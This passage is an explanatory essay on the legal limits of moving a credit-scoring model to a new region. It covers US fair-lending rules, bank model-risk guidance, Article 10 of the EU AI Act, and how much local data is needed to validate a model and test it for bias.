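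The CFPB's reading doesn't bind the courts. By the agency's own count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, and two have assumed such claims exist without deciding the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concludes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. Claims also remain possible under some state laws and, if the southern loans are mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act. A lender that stopped measuring its model's effects on minorities would therefore be taking a risk, even though it no longer has a reason to measure them under the federal regulation.

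### Regional cut-offs and corrections for groups

Region is not a protected characteristic under Regulation B, so the regulation does not forbid a separate southern model, a base-rate correction or a southern cut-off. The FDIC manual accepts that a bank might have several cut-offs, each tailored to a specific population. The Finnish ruling against a score based partly on place of residence suggests that other countries may be stricter.

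The lender's reasons could matter, however. Raising the cut-off in the region with more defaults, as in the earlier example, would let the lender approve more people who would repay. Doing this to gain customers is an ordinary business decision. But if the lender does it to approve more people from a minority concentrated in that region, the region may count as an intentional proxy, because the new commentary covers advantaging people as well as disadvantaging them. The commentary gives no guidance on mixed motives. A careful lender would check the effect on minorities before choosing its cut-off, and might then find it hard to show which motive it had.

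The southern lender may use different values of the constant k for farmers and wage earners, but not for women and men or for people of different races.

Coots and colleagues show how this restriction can make risk estimates less accurate. They studied 79,251 three-year loans that an American online platform made in 2019 using an automated model that left out race and gender. Loans to black borrowers earned the lender 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The platform had withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the platform's features to find out why returns differed. Their model underestimated the risk of black borrowers and overestimated that of women, so women were probably paying too much for their loans. Including race and gender would have corrected both errors,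 but the researchers conclude that it would have broken the law.

The evidence is limited because the platform inferred race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names, and the returns cover only people who took out loans. But the conflict doesn't depend on the exact figures. A law that forbids lenders to use a characteristic will sometimes require them to keep an error they know about. Defenders of the ban can answer that, in this case, a lender allowed to use race to correct its scores would charge black borrowers more, which is what Congress meant to prevent.

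Since July 2026, for-profit lenders also may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise have difficulty borrowing. They could previously limit these programmes to members of a particular group.

### Guidance for banks

Bank supervisors are concerned that a bad model can lose the bank money, whereas discrimination law is mainly about which applicants a model harms. In April 2026 the three main federal bank supervisors replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance. The new text is the closest thing in American rules to a direct statement about moving a model. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, the Federal Reserve recommends that the bank consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and review the risk controls.

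A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If it has an urgent reason to start earlier, it can limit how much it uses the model or watch it more closely. The southern lender could, for example, cap its southern lending until the first outcomes arrive. The guidance also applies to bought models, even if the seller keeps the formula secret. The bank should understand what data the seller used and compare the model's predictions with outcomes among its own customers.

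The guidance isn't compulsory. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors won't criticize a bank for not following it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC, which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models at the same time. The supervisors expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the southern lender's loans average $10,000, all 100,000 of its finished northern loans total $1 billion, so the lender is far below that size. If it isn't a bank, the guidance doesn't apply to it.

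The FDIC's 2007 manual was firmer, advising banks in most cases to use a scoring model only for the product, range of loan sizes and market it was developed for. Examiners were to check whether a bank entering a new market had done an analysis similar in scope to the original validation.

The supervisors argue for flexibility because risks differ between banks, and a practice that is right for one can be wasteful for another. The FDIC manual also acknowledged that validation can be expensive, particularly for smaller banks, but added that using unvalidated models can cost even more. The size threshold makes sense for protecting the banking system, which a small lender's mistakes seldom threaten, but less sense for protecting applicants, because small lenders are the usual buyers of generic scorecards and have the fewest local outcomes to check them with.

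### Article 10 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to use local data. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating people's creditworthiness and deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have come under the second. The Act covers only AI systems, so a lender with a very simple scorecard would first have to establish whether the scorecard is one.

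Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The data must also reflect what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will be used, to the extent that its purpose requires. A model fitted only to northern wage earners would have difficulty meeting that standard in a region of farmers. So would a national poverty formula that captured only half of the gap in living standards between the coast and the interior.

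Refitting the weights on southern loans partly meets the requirement, but two problems remain. First, the 600 loans cover only people the lender accepted, while the model will score everyone who applies. Second, the features were still chosen using northern records. The Act defines training data as the data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, and records used only to choose features don't obviously qualify. But Article 10 also requires developers to examine their design choices and their assumptions about what the data measure. A southern lender should therefore test the assumption that a salary account indicates steady income, whichever data set suggested it.

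The lender's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops a system and is responsible for its data, documentation and formal assessment, while a deployer only uses it and has lighter duties, such as monitoring and human oversight. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), a bank that substantially changes a scoring system becomes a provider. A small bank that buys a national scorecard could therefore take on the heavier duties by refitting it for its own region, which gives the bank a reason to leave the weights alone even if the model is worse as a result. The seller could reduce this problem by including regional refitting in its own formal assessment, because under the Act a change is substantial only if the provider did not plan for it.

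These duties start on 2 December 2027 for both credit scoring and public benefits. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay should give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidelines that turn the law into practical steps. This is a fair reason when a phrase like "sufficiently representative" has no agreed measure, but the delay leaves applicants without the new protections for another 16 months. Isaca, an association of IT professionals, advises banks to test for bias now, because fixing a model can take months. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

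The same amendment made it easier to test for bias. Providers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. They must pseudonymise the data, restrict access, delete the data after the check and document their reasons. A European lender may therefore be able to measure the gap between groups more accurately than an American lender, which generally can't ask applicants about race and has to infer it, as the platform in Coots and colleagues' study did.

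### How much local data is enough

Regulation B requires "sufficient" experience and Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data, but neither gives a number. The FDIC's figure of 1,000 good and 1,000 bad accounts describes normal practice, not a legal minimum. A lender that does not want to test its model can argue for a long time that it has too few loans, and if it refuses most southern applicants, it may never have enough.

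The 600 southern loans would allow only a rough test. If the refitted model had a measured ranking accuracy of 0.70, the true value could be from 0.65 to 0.75. That would show that the model is better than guessing, but not that it works as well as the northern one.

A bias test would be even less precise. If 60% of the southern borrowers belong to an ethnic minority and the model would refuse about half of all repayers, the lender could measure the difference between the two groups' refusal rates among repayers to within about nine percentage points either way. Article 10 requires developers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but neither it nor Regulation B specifies which fairness measure to use. The impossibility results mean that a lender usually can't satisfy every measure at once.

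Lenders can get a better answer by sharing data. Regulation B allows them to pool their records, and Article 10 allows data sets to meet the standard in combination. Four southern lenders with 600 loans each would have about 600 defaults in total, which would halve the margin of error on ranking accuracy compared with one lender's data alone. Regulation B would still require each lender to check the shared model on its own borrowers.
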